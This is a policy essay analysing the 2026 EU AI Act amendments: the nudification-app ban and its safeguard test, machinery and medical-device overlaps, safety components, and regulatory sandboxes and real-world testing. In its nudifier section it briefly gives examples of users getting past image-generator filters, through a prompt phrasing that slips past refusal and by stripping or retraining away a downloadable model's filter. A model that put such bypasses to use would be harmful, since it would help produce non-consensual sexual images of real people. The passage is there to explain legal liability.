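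That exception is important to honest providers because the obvious way to check a filter is to try to get past it, and a successful attempt creates illegal material. The recitals mention such testing as a legitimate activity, but the defence has to exist under national law, so a company that tests its model in several countries has to check the law in each one.

### Three systems under the test

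The easiest case is a "nudifier" app, where users upload a photo of a clothed person and get back a nude one. Producing such images is the app's intended purpose, so the analysis stops at the first question and the quality of the app's filters is irrelevant. Terms of use that let customers upload only pictures of themselves are unlikely to help the seller if the advertisements suggest otherwise.

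A nudifier app could be legal if everyone depicted consents. Under the recitals, its provider should distribute it in a way that allows the provider to collect and demonstrate consent reliably. A box that the user ticks on someone else's behalf would be unlikely to be enough. The app might have to check that the user is the person in the photo, which few sellers of nudifiers are likely to want.

The second case is a general image generator that runs on its provider's website and has filters. It is meant to make pictures of all kinds, so the first question does not decide the case. If it can edit uploaded photos of people and its model was trained on some nude images, sexual misuse is easy to foresee, and the outcome depends on the safeguards.

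An image generator might refuse requests to undress someone and scan each finished picture, but users discover that asking for a "wet, transparent dress" sometimes gets through. That discovery alone does not make the generator illegal, because the provider may have had state-of-the-art filters. But if 50 people report the trick and it still works a month later, the provider has failed to correct reported misuse. A provider that runs the system on its own website has little excuse for this failure, because it can change the filter for every user at once.

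Grok in early 2026 would probably have been this kind of case. It was a general assistant, and the dispute would have been about whether its safeguards before the outcry were adequate.

For the third case, suppose a developer releases an image generator that anyone can download, with a filter that blocks nude images, and users remove the filter. The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its rules, but not from the bans or Article 50.

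The original developer's responsibility depends on how someone removes the filter. Deleting one line of code is not a significant technical modification. The misuse was foreseeable, and a filter that anyone can switch off in a minute is probably not adequate. If someone has to retrain the model on thousands of nude photos to remove the filter, the original developer has a strong defence. Whoever then offers the retrained version as a nudifier becomes the provider of a banned system.

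People commonly share and install small add-on files that teach an image model new subjects, a practice that falls between these two cases. An add-on takes real technical work to make, but installing one can take a few minutes and using it requires no such work. The law does not clearly address this practice, so it is uncertain whether an authority would call it a significant modification.

A developer that releases its model openly also has trouble correcting it, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The recitals require corrective measures only if they are reasonable for the specific system, taking into account how the provider released it. For example, the developer could fix the next version and stop distributing the old one. It could also choose safeguards that are harder to remove after release, such as training the model without nude images. Users cannot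 delete that safeguard as they could a filter, although someone can still retrain the model.

The ban may not apply to a downloadable model at all, since Article 5 refers only to AI systems. According to Reed Smith, the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 make this distinction for marking, so a complete open-source system has to comply but a model or tool that someone else can build into a system does not. However, the recitals to the ban mention open-source releases, so lawmakers clearly did not want to exclude them all. A developer that publishes a model with a ready-made interface is almost certainly covered, while one that publishes only the model could at least argue that it is not.

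### Is the test too vague?

A provider whose system fails the test faces the Act's highest maximum fine, yet many of the test's terms are vague. Nobody can look up what makes an outcome "reasonably foreseeable", a safeguard "adequate" or a modification "significant". The test sets no acceptable failure rate, so a provider whose filter lets through 2 in 10,000 attempts cannot know in advance whether that is good enough.

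For now, providers have little guidance on the new bans and must rely mainly on the recitals. The Commission published guidelines on the original bans in February 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that these do not cover the new ones.

The recitals partly answer the objection. They tie adequacy to the state of the art, which a company can learn by looking at what its competitors do, and they list fairly concrete measures. They also stress that the ban is narrow, because it applies to realistic pictures of identifiable people and requires only reasonable measures from providers who never wanted their system to produce such material. On this basis, the European Parliament and Council of the EU consider the interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to do business proportionate.

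I find this mostly convincing for large providers. They already employ people to test their filters, and a fixed failure rate would soon have been out of date. It is less comforting for a small developer, who may not know what the state of the art is and cannot risk being the test case. The safest course is to block all nudity. The ban does not require that, and the recitals explicitly leave room for artistic nudes and medical images, but the Act does not oblige providers to allow them.

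Developers who release their systems openly have a stronger complaint. They get some leniency on corrections, but they have to predict what strangers will do with their system after release and how much technical effort an authority will consider "significant". The alternative, exempting open releases, would have left a serious gap, because the seller of a nudifier could have published the app under an open licence and carried on.

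### What has happened since 2 December?

On 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that the ban on nudification apps now applied (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Brussels Times gave the date as 1 December, a day early. Jarovsky pointed out that the grace period for marking also expired on 2 December, so providers of older image generators had two deadlines at once (*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

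No authority appears to have announced a case under either rule in the first three days. This is unsurprising, because an authority must first notice a suspicious system, test it and hear the provider's side. Providers do not have to submit their safeguards for approval, although Euronews reported in May that they would all have to "prove" their safety by this date.

Some countries may have no authority ready to do that. In late November, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times. Belgium intends to give its telecoms regulator the central role, but its parliament has not yet approved the necessary law or set a date for the vote. The gap matters more for small nudifier apps built on somebody else's model than for Grok. National authorities are mostly responsible for those apps, while Grok comes under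 the AI Office because xAI also developed the underlying model.

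## How are AI systems in machinery, medical devices and other regulated products treated?

The 2024 text would have applied the AI Act directly to high-risk AI in products covered by twelve EU safety laws, in addition to those laws. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI requirements for machinery will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. Medical devices, toys, lifts and the products under eight other laws remain subject to both the AI Act and their own laws, but the Commission has to identify AI Act requirements that those laws already cover, and may limit the overlapping requirements. The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether the AI in a product is high-risk.

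| | 2024 text | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Section A: the Act applies directly | No change, but guidelines on the overlap | Section B: requirements come through the Machinery Regulation |
| "Safety component" | Leaves "safety function" undefined | No change | Defines "safety function" and adds three rules |
| Requirements that product law already covers | Apply, though companies may combine the work | No change | The Commission may limit them and must specify how by 2 August 2027 |
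| Application to become a notified body | Separate one for the AI Act | Single one, if the product law provides for it | Single one, if the product law provides for it |
| Existing notified bodies for products | May assess AI on certain conditions | Must also apply for designation within 18 months | Must also apply for designation by 28 January 2028 |

### Two laws for one product

Suppose a factory's robot arm has a camera system that stops it when a person comes near. Machinery law requires the manufacturer to make the arm safe, whatever technology it uses. The AI Act also regulates the AI itself, including whether the training images showed people in wheelchairs, whether the system keeps logs, and whether someone can override it.

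It is debatable how much the AI Act and product law repeat each other. In the recitals to the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU say that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. A few recitals later, they justify the change for machinery by saying that the two might overlap.

The 2024 text already let manufacturers avoid doing the same work twice. Products in Section A of Annex I go through a single conformity assessment, which follows the product's own law and includes the AI requirements. The manufacturer may also deal with AI risks in its existing risk-management and quality systems. The complaint about "double regulation" was therefore mostly about having to satisfy two sets of requirements, rather than going through two assessments.

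Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, including the classification rule in Article 6(1) and a new rule on testing in real conditions. Manufacturers do not have to meet the Act's other requirements until the EU writes them into the sector's own legislation.

### The dispute that stopped the April talks

The Parliament wanted to delete Section A and move all its laws to Section B, as Inside Privacy reported in March. The Commission had not planned this and promised only guidelines on how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together, according to its proposal on the parliamentary exchange platform IPEX.

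Negotiators already agreed on the new dates for the high-risk rules when they met on 28 April. But the talks collapsed at around 2 a.m. after 12 hours, according to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The Parliament insisted on the move to Section B and the Council refused. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) lists the details of the ban on nudification apps as another point of contention, but most accounts attribute the collapse to the dispute over products.

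Germany supported the Parliament, although it is a member of the Council. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted to exempt industrial AI from the Act where possible, and a spokesperson for Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the technology industry, warned of up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs. That figure is an upper limit from an interested party, and is about a hundred times the Commission's lower estimate of the savings from its whole package.

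The opponents feared that the Act would split into separate rules for different products. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP, told reporters that a complete shift would create "twelve separate compliance logics". A company selling AI for lifts, toys and medical devices might then have to follow three versions of the same rule on training data. Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, accepted the case for reducing overlaps but warned that the result could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society organisations had raised the same concern.

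Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee writing the AI standards, raised the more practical objection that changing the Act's structure would invalidate some of the committee's work, which had relied on that structure for years. The standards were already late, so a change that delayed them further would have been hard to defend.

The compromise of 7 May took another nine hours. Arba Kokalari, the Parliament's other lead negotiator, said the Parliament had wanted to move twelve laws but the Council accepted only the one on machinery, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. She denied that this was a concession to Germany alone, since many European companies had complained about the rules for machines. The German government had hoped for more but decided to approve the deal.

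### What counts as a safety component?

AI that is part of a regulated product, rather than the product itself, is high-risk under Annex I only if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment.

The 2024 definition of a safety component covers parts that fulfil a safety function and parts whose failure endangers people or property. The final law keeps both criteria but clarifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. According to the recitals, the old wording could have made more AI high-risk than the level of risk justified.

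Article 6 now contains three more rules:

- Under paragraph 1a, AI is not a safety component if companies use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Under paragraph 1b, AI is a safety component despite paragraph 1a if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Under paragraph 1c, an outside assessment does not count if the product needs it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety.

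A factory might use AI to plan shorter movements for a robot arm, reducing the time per part from 12 seconds to 10. The arm stands behind a fence, and opening the gate cuts the power. If the AI fails, the factory loses a few seconds or a few parts, so under paragraph 1a the AI is not a safety component.

If the factory removes the fence so that people can work beside the arm, the same AI could swing the arm into someone's head by planning a movement badly. Paragraph 1b then makes the AI a safety component, even if the manufacturer markets it only for productivity.

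Many machines will fall between the two. The arm might have no fence but carry a conventional sensor that stops it on contact, regardless of the AI's instructions. The Act does not specify whether a company may consider this safeguard when assessing whether a failure "would endanger" anyone. It would be sensible to allow this if the sensor works independently of the AI and stops the arm in time, but the manufacturer would need evidence of both. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to classify and document borderline cases early, particularly where a system could be either an assistance function or a safety-critical control.

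AI that stops the arm when a person approaches is much easier to classify because its intended purpose is to prevent injuries. It therefore fulfils a safety function, and there is no need to consider what would happen if it failed. It is high-risk if the law also requires an outside assessment.

Paragraph 1c mostly concerns radio equipment. A wireless smoke alarm might use AI to tell smoke from steam, which is clearly a safety function. But if the alarm needs an outside assessment only because its transmitter could disturb other devices, the AI is not high-risk under this route. It might be high-risk if interference could silence the alarm itself, because paragraph 1c covers only interference that does not affect health and safety.

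The new rules narrow the definition less than paragraph 1a alone would suggest, because paragraph 1b brings back any optimiser that could hurt someone. They may make a real difference when only property is at risk. If a fault in the cycle-time AI could wreck an expensive arm but injure nobody, the general definition seems to cover the AI, because it mentions property. Paragraph 1a seems to exclude the AI, and paragraph 1b may not bring it back, because that paragraph mentions only health and safety.

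### Machinery moves to Section B

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, and the amendments did not change that date. The amendments require the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III of the regulation, which contains the health and safety requirements for machines. The Commission will do this through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

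These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the date on which the high-risk rules start for other regulated products. They have to reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management, data, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity (Chapter III, Section 2)
- quality management systems (Article 17)
- keeping the logs (Article 19)
- monitoring after the sale (Article 72)
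- reporting serious incidents (Article 73)

The level of protection must be "consistent" with that of the AI Act. The Commission therefore has some freedom to adapt the wording to machines, but it cannot drop a subject from the list. The delegated acts will also apply directly in Northern Ireland, according to a memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website.

The list, however, omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires an employer that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to trained people and to inform workers before using it on them. That article no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to replace it. General workplace safety law still requires employers to train and inform staff who use machines, but it was not written with AI in mind. The AI Act's maximum fines do not apply to these systems either, so penalties depend on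 how each member state enforces the Machinery Regulation.

The exemption does not cover every use of a machine. If a robot also rates how fast warehouse workers do their jobs, that use falls under Annex III, and the AI Act applies to it directly.

#### Is there a gap until 2028?

Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), think that lawmakers have left workers exposed. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, they imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

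This example shows why logs matter, and the delegated acts will have to require them. But the forklift would lack such rules today even without the move to Section B, because the high-risk rules for all regulated products start only in August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation also addresses AI before then. Its Annex I, Part A, lists machines and components that always need assessment by a notified body, and two of the entries concern AI. ETUC reports that several industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the independent assessment for these two entries until at least 24 months after it finishes the relevant guidance. In their *Joint industry position*, the associations argue that disagreement over which products are covered can affect how engineers design a machine's architecture. ETUC opposed the postponement, and the final law does not contain one.

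The main risk is that the Commission will be late. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied on 2 August 2028 even if the standards weren't finished. In Section B, they apply only once the Commission has adopted its delegated acts. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this to four, so to meet the August date the Commission should adopt the acts by early April 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers will need them much earlier if they have to redesign anything. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for the guidelines on high-risk systems, so the unions have some reason to worry.

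#### Borrowed standards

The EU does not yet have standards for AI in machinery. Until it does, a manufacturer can follow the harmonised standards under the AI Act instead, and authorities must then presume that its system meets the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation.

Most of the standards and requirements this arrangement relies on are not yet in place. The European Parliament's research service reports that one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. The Machinery Regulation also does not yet contain the AI requirements that such standards would help a machine meet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to carry out their risk assessments anyway, using current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

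Ståhl and Romani object that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They are right, so the delegated acts matter more than the borrowed standards.

#### The smaller change for aviation

Civil aviation was already in Section B. The 2024 Act required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules. The amendments extend this requirement to rules under seven more articles of the aviation regulation. Lawmakers described the extension as a technical correction.

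The Commission's duty is weaker for aviation than for machinery. It must take the AI requirements "into account" in aviation rules, but it has no deadline for writing them and does not have to reach a consistent level of protection.

### Limiting duplicated requirements for other products

For products covered by the eleven laws still in Section A, the new Article 2(13) instead lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements on two conditions. The product law must give equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and the limitation must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

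By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify the systems, the requirements and the conditions. Only requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 are eligible. These articles contain most of a provider's obligations, but not the duties of deployers in Articles 26 and 27.

For example, the manufacturer of an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs must already run a risk-management process under EU medical device law, so the Commission might decide that this process can replace part of Article 9. Exempting such systems from Article 10, which requires the provider to examine its training data for bias, would be harder to justify. A system trained mostly on pale skin may miss cancers on dark skin, and the manufacturer could overlook this if it measures only average performance across all patients.

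The first condition refers to health, safety "or" fundamental rights, so read alone it might allow the Commission to rely on a product rule that protects safety as well as the AI Act does but offers much less protection against discrimination. The second condition should prevent this, because relying on such a rule would lower the overall level of protection.

Under the final law, this mechanism uses delegated acts. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to one, or six if either asks for more time. Early coverage is unreliable on this point because several reports on the May agreement, including Agence Europe's, mention implementing acts, which the Parliament cannot veto.

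If the Commission does nothing, manufacturers of medical devices and toys must meet all the AI Act's requirements from August 2028. Delay by the Commission is therefore a risk mainly for these manufacturers, while for machinery the risk falls mainly on people who work near the machines.

Two softer measures may help sooner. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on how companies can combine AI and product requirements in their risk management, quality management and documentation. It must also ask "without undue delay" for the European standardisation organisations to write standards that cover both sets of requirements, which could let a toy manufacturer, for example, follow one document instead of comparing two.

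### Who assesses the AI?

Many organisations that want to become notified bodies under the AI Act already hold a designation for medical devices or other products. The amendments let them submit a single application and go through a unified assessment for both laws, but only if the product law provides for this. A body designated under several Section A laws has to apply only once for the AI Act, and its AI Act designation covers all of them.

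Existing notified bodies for products can assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act, provided their national authority has already checked that they are independent and have the necessary competence in AI. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

It is unclear what happens to a body that applies on time but is still waiting for an answer after that date. Article 43(3) sets only the deadline to apply, which suggests that the body could continue. However, the recitals describe a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would run out about six months before most manufacturers need an assessment. The article is the binding text, but it would be better for the Commission to clarify this before 2028.

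#### Can the manufacturer still assess its own product?

Some product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards do without a notified body. Companies feared they would lose this option if their products contained high-risk AI. The final law makes clear that they keep it.

To use self-assessment, manufacturers must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt if standards are missing) covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system itself. The only standard published by October 2026 covers the provider's quality management, which is a separate duty. For now, the manufacturer of a lift with high-risk AI could not choose self-assessment even if lift law allowed it. This will change only if the other standards are published in time.

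Some products are high-risk both because they are regulated products and because they serve a use listed in Annex III. Their providers follow the product law's assessment procedure and do not need a second one for Annex III.

#### Codes for what each body can assess

A notified body that is good at testing medical software may lack the expertise to test talking toys, so a new Annex XIV lists codes that define what each body is competent to assess. Eleven codes cover the remaining product laws, three cover biometric systems such as emotion recognition, and eight cover the underlying technology.

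A notified body assessing AI that looks for fractures in X-ray images would need the codes for medical devices (AIP 0111) and for systems that process images and video (AIH 0204). One assessing a doll that chats through a language model would need the codes for toys (AIP 0102) and generative AI (AIH 0301). The product codes start at 0102 because 0101 would have been the code for machinery. The Commission can add or remove codes as the technology changes.

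#### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, also overlaps with the AI Act. If a high-risk system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities must treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The AI Act's new Article 42(3) repeats this existing rule, so its main benefit is that readers of the AI Act will now find it. Manufacturers of medical devices do not benefit, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to those devices.

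The AI Office's responsibility for assessing certain systems itself belongs to its new enforcement role.

### Was it right to single out machinery?

Industry was pleased with the outcome for machinery but disappointed with almost everything else. DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a "missed opportunity" for medical devices, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The association says 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are SMEs or start-ups, which will still face overlapping obligations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, saw little genuine simplification in the agreement.

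The medical companies have a fair point about consistency. The recitals justify a separate approach for machinery by citing the "specific nature" of machines and their sector, but do not explain what is specific about it. Manufacturers of medical devices could say the same about their products, which EU law already regulates in great detail. Political pressure probably explains the choice better than any technical difference between machinery and medical devices.

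That does not mean medical devices should have moved too, because the AI Act's data requirements address failures like the one in the skin cancer example. Article 2(13) also gives manufacturers a way to remove real duplication, if they can show the Commission where it is. Since 95% of these manufacturers are small, the simplified documentation form should help somewhat.

BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, objected that the deal removed critical AI systems from the rules and allowed future delegated acts that could undermine existing safeguards. The first criticism is too strong if the Commission restores the requirements for machinery through another law, as it is supposed to. The second is harder to dismiss. The two conditions in Article 2(13) are sound, but the Commission decides whether a product law gives equivalent protection, and manufacturers will have more time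 and money than consumer groups to argue about each requirement.

Ståhl and Romani add that the move was unnecessary because the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplicated work. The high-risk rules had not started, so companies had never been able to try these. It would have been reasonable to publish the guidelines on combining requirements first and see how much duplication remained. Lawmakers instead moved machinery in July 2026 and asked for the guidelines by August 2027.

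Testing companies have said less in public. Intertek says in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the change reduces duplication but not urgency, because the Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it benefits when manufacturers feel they should hurry. But the date is correct, and a manufacturer could easily miss it after reading that the EU had "delayed" its AI rules.

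### How far has the Commission got?

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published drafts of the delegated acts for machinery or those under Article 2(13). Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that the Commission had "launched a proposal" to amend the Machinery Regulation, but they may have meant the mandate in the omnibus.

Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, describe a review of around 670 existing machinery standards in preparation for January 2027. The Commission will restrict those that do not fully cover new requirements, including AI safety. A non-binding guide to the Machinery Regulation is also in preparation, with one subgroup working on AI.

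Manufacturers with certificates under the old directive can keep using them until they expire. If a new AI safety requirement applies to the product, they need a supplementary certificate from a notified body, but this certificate can be limited to that requirement. For a company adding one new AI component to a well-tested machine, this should be much cheaper than certifying the whole machine again.

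The Commission also planned to propose a broader revision of EU product law, including the rules on standards and market surveillance, in the third quarter of 2026. The framework that machinery has just moved into could therefore change again before the AI requirements take effect.

A manufacturer now designing a robot arm for sale in late 2028 cannot know the exact wording of the rules it will have to follow. The best guide is Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, because the delegated acts must reflect them. It would be risky to leave out logs or skip checks on the training data on the assumption that the Commission won't require them.

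## Where can AI systems be tested before they are sold?

The AI Act does not require a company to get permission to test an AI system in its own laboratory. To try a high-risk system on real people before selling it, the company can join a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the project, or run the test itself under a plan that an authority has approved. The 2026 amendments give member states another year to open their sandboxes, and they allow the AI Office to run one of its own. They also extend the rules on real-world testing from sensitive uses such as hiring (Annex III) to regulated products such as lifts and cars (Annex I).

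| | 2024 text | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes must be running by | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2027 |
| Sandbox run by the AI Office | None | Optional, planned from 2028 | Optional, no date |
| Real-world test inside a sandbox | No rule on combining the plans | Part of the sandbox plan | Part of the sandbox plan |
| Tests outside a sandbox: Annex I, Section A | Not covered | Same rules as for Annex III | Same rules as for Annex III |
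| Tests outside a sandbox: Annex I, Section B | Not covered | Under agreements between member states and the Commission | Under frameworks that member states may adopt |

### What a sandbox offers

A sandbox is a supervised project rather than a place. Suppose a start-up is developing software that scores school exams, which is an Annex III use. It agrees a written plan with the authority that sets out what it will test, how, under what conditions and for how long. Officials then advise it on meeting the Act's requirements, for example on whether it has checked enough essays by non-native speakers. If the start-up also wants to try the software at two schools, that test now goes into the same plan.

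At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did and learned. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must count the report in the start-up's favour, but the start-up still has to complete its conformity assessment.

The main legal benefit is that authorities cannot fine the start-up for breaching the AI Act as long as it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The start-up must still compensate anyone it harms.

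The protection can also cover fines under another law, but only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the project and gave guidance. A company that uses personal data therefore has good reason to want the data protection authority involved. The 2024 text already required that authority's involvement. The amendments also require the Commission's detailed rules on sandboxes to cover the role of data protection authorities, which the proposal did not.

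Joining a sandbox does not by itself make using personal data lawful. Article 59 lets participants reuse data collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain systems in the public interest. In its comments on the draft detailed rules, the EDPS (2026) asked the Commission to state clearly that other participants still need a legal ground under data protection law.

For now, protection from fines is worth little to the exam-scoring start-up, because the high-risk rules for its software do not apply until 2 December 2027. If it starts selling before then, it can continue afterwards without meeting those rules, unless it significantly changes the design. Software sold to public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A start-up in a hurry may well prefer selling early to months of supervision.

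### How many sandboxes are there, and do they work?

Few member states seemed likely to meet the original deadline. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, cites Deirdre Ahern's August 2025 count. Only Spain had a sandbox in operation, while five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans. These figures cover 26 of the 27 member states. The count is more than a year old, so other sandboxes may have opened since.

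The new deadline still leaves companies little time. Suppose a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, and a start-up applies at once. If the authority takes the full three months it is allowed to decide, the start-up would have one month left before the high-risk rules apply. Countries that cannot run a sandbox alone may share one or join an existing one.

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December, the Spanish supervisor AESIA drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines are probably the best evidence so far that an AI sandbox can be useful, because they also help companies that never took part. But they do not show that the 12 systems became safer or reached the market sooner.

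Most of the other evidence comes from financial technology, where the United Kingdom introduced sandboxes in 2016. According to Marcelin, studies suggest that those sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. I am cautious about applying these findings to AI. Financial firms often need a licence before they can serve customers, so a sandbox gives them access they could not otherwise have, whereas most providers of Annex III systems can assess their own products. Authorities also choose who takes part, and promising firms might have attracted investors anyway. The World Bank warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of financial sandboxes.

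### The AI Office's own sandbox

The AI Office may set up a sandbox only for the systems it supervises, which are mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Office must work closely with national authorities, particularly if a project raises questions under other EU laws. Member states may still run sandboxes for the systems they supervise.

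SMEs and small mid-caps get priority access to the EU sandbox, but most of them will not qualify to use it. A 20-person company that builds a tutoring app on another developer's model, for example, normally comes under its national authority, so it cannot use the EU sandbox. A start-up that trained its own general-purpose model could, as could a small supplier whose system is part of a very large platform.

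The European Commission said in its explanatory memorandum that the AI Office would set up the sandbox "as from 2028". Under both the draft article and the final law, the AI Office is allowed, but not required, to do so.

### Testing outside a sandbox

A company that tests outside a sandbox gets no advice and no protection from fines, but it does not need to be admitted to one. Article 60 allows testing outside a sandbox only for high-risk systems. The 2024 version covered Annex III systems, and the 2026 amendments add products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Testing rules specific to those products still apply, so the maker of an AI system that looks for fractures, for example, must also follow the EU rules on clinical investigations.

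The amendments did not change the conditions for these tests:

- The market surveillance authority must approve the testing plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The company must register most tests in the EU database, and it must be based in the EU or have a representative there.
- A test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why.
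- Participants must give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people concerned.
- The company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system decides.
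- After a serious incident, the company must report it and fix the problem immediately. If it cannot, it must suspend or end the test.
- The company is liable for any damage.

The authority can also inspect a test without warning, order changes to it, or stop it.

### Cars, aircraft and machines

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. They can be tested in the Act's sandboxes only once the EU has written the high-risk requirements into the laws for their sector. The new Article 60a allows tests outside a sandbox before then, but only in member states that choose to permit them.

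The Commission had proposed voluntary written agreements with interested member states that would set the requirements for the tests. Only three paragraphs of Article 60 would have applied automatically, covering when a company may test, participants' right to withdraw and liability for damage. The draft itself therefore did not require companies to obtain participants' consent, although it guaranteed their right to withdraw it.

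The final law has much stronger minimum safeguards. A member state that wants to allow such tests must adopt a framework, alone or with others, and notify the Commission before implementing it. The framework must include nearly all the conditions listed above, a testing plan and clear rules on who is accountable. However, the Commission no longer helps set the terms. It receives the framework, but Article 60a gives it no power to approve or reject it.

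Under the proposal, the maker of a factory robot could have used Article 60 in every member state. Because machinery has moved to Section B, the maker now needs a country with a framework, even though the move was meant to help machine makers.

### A braking system on public roads

Suppose a car manufacturer has developed an AI system that brakes when a cyclist comes up beside a turning car. The manufacturer wants to test the system in 20 cars in two towns for six months. Preventing collisions is a safety function and cars need outside approval, so the system is high-risk.

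The manufacturer first needs a country with a framework. If the second town lies across a border, the neighbouring country must have one too. The test must also check whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, so a trial that only measures whether drivers like the system would not qualify.

The manufacturer then agrees a plan with the authority, which for cars will probably be the one that approves vehicles. The plan might limit the cars to certain streets and to trained drivers who can override the brakes. The 30-day rule does not apply, so the manufacturer cannot treat the authority's silence as agreement. The authorities must cooperate and remove practical obstacles, for instance if the manufacturer needs access to a junction.

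EU vehicle law continues to apply, but Article 60a(6) limits its effect "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". Presumably, a rule requiring approval of the braking system before it goes on the road would not apply, since the test would otherwise be impossible. It is much less clear whether a rule that only makes the test slower or more expensive would still apply.

The drivers must consent freely, which needs some care if they are the manufacturer's own employees. Consent is harder to apply to the cyclists. The Act defines the subject of a test as someone who "participates" in it, and a cyclist who happens to ride past does not participate in any ordinary sense. Nobody could ask every cyclist in two towns for consent either. The cyclists' protection therefore depends on the plan and on the framework's general duty to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, even though they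 are the people most at risk if the system fails. The GDPR covers any camera footage in which someone could identify them.

Suppose one of the cars brakes hard for a shadow, and the driver behind crashes into it and is seriously injured. The manufacturer must report the accident and correct the fault immediately. If finding the cause takes three weeks, it must suspend the test in the meantime. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends for good.

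Market surveillance authorities can also suspend or end a test under Article 76, and a new sentence in Article 76(1) gives the same role to the sector's authority. However, the revised Article 2(2) does not list Article 76 among the provisions that apply to Section B products. The new sentence would make little sense if the sector's authority lacked this power, but a careful government would restate the power in its framework.

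The compulsory minimum for Article 60a tests omits two of the conditions for Article 60 tests. The manufacturer does not have to register the test in the EU database, which makes it harder for authorities elsewhere to learn of it. The system's decisions also do not have to be reversible. This makes sense for brakes, because nobody can undo an emergency stop, but it also removes the explicit requirement that someone be able to disregard the system. A framework can still require that the driver be able to override the system, and frameworks for road tests should include this requirement.

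### Will the rules differ between countries?

Marcelin warns that some authorities may get more money and staff than others, and that providers may deliberately choose "less stringent" sandboxes. Under the Act, taking part in one country's sandbox is supposed to have the same legal effects throughout the EU, so a company has an incentive to pick the least strict authority and could then use the exit report in every member state.

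The main remedy is an implementing act in which the Commission must set common rules for all sandboxes. It published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The draft would make participation free for SMEs and let authorities recover their costs from larger companies, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* explains. It also covers the selection of participants, the contents of the sandbox plan, exit reports and suspension.

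Authorities could prioritize particular sectors each year, and one criterion for selecting projects is their "economic viability". The EDPS objected that authorities may be unable to judge this and that the AI Act does not mention it. The objection seems right, because AI regulators have no particular skill at predicting commercial success, and the start-ups that most need help may look the least viable.

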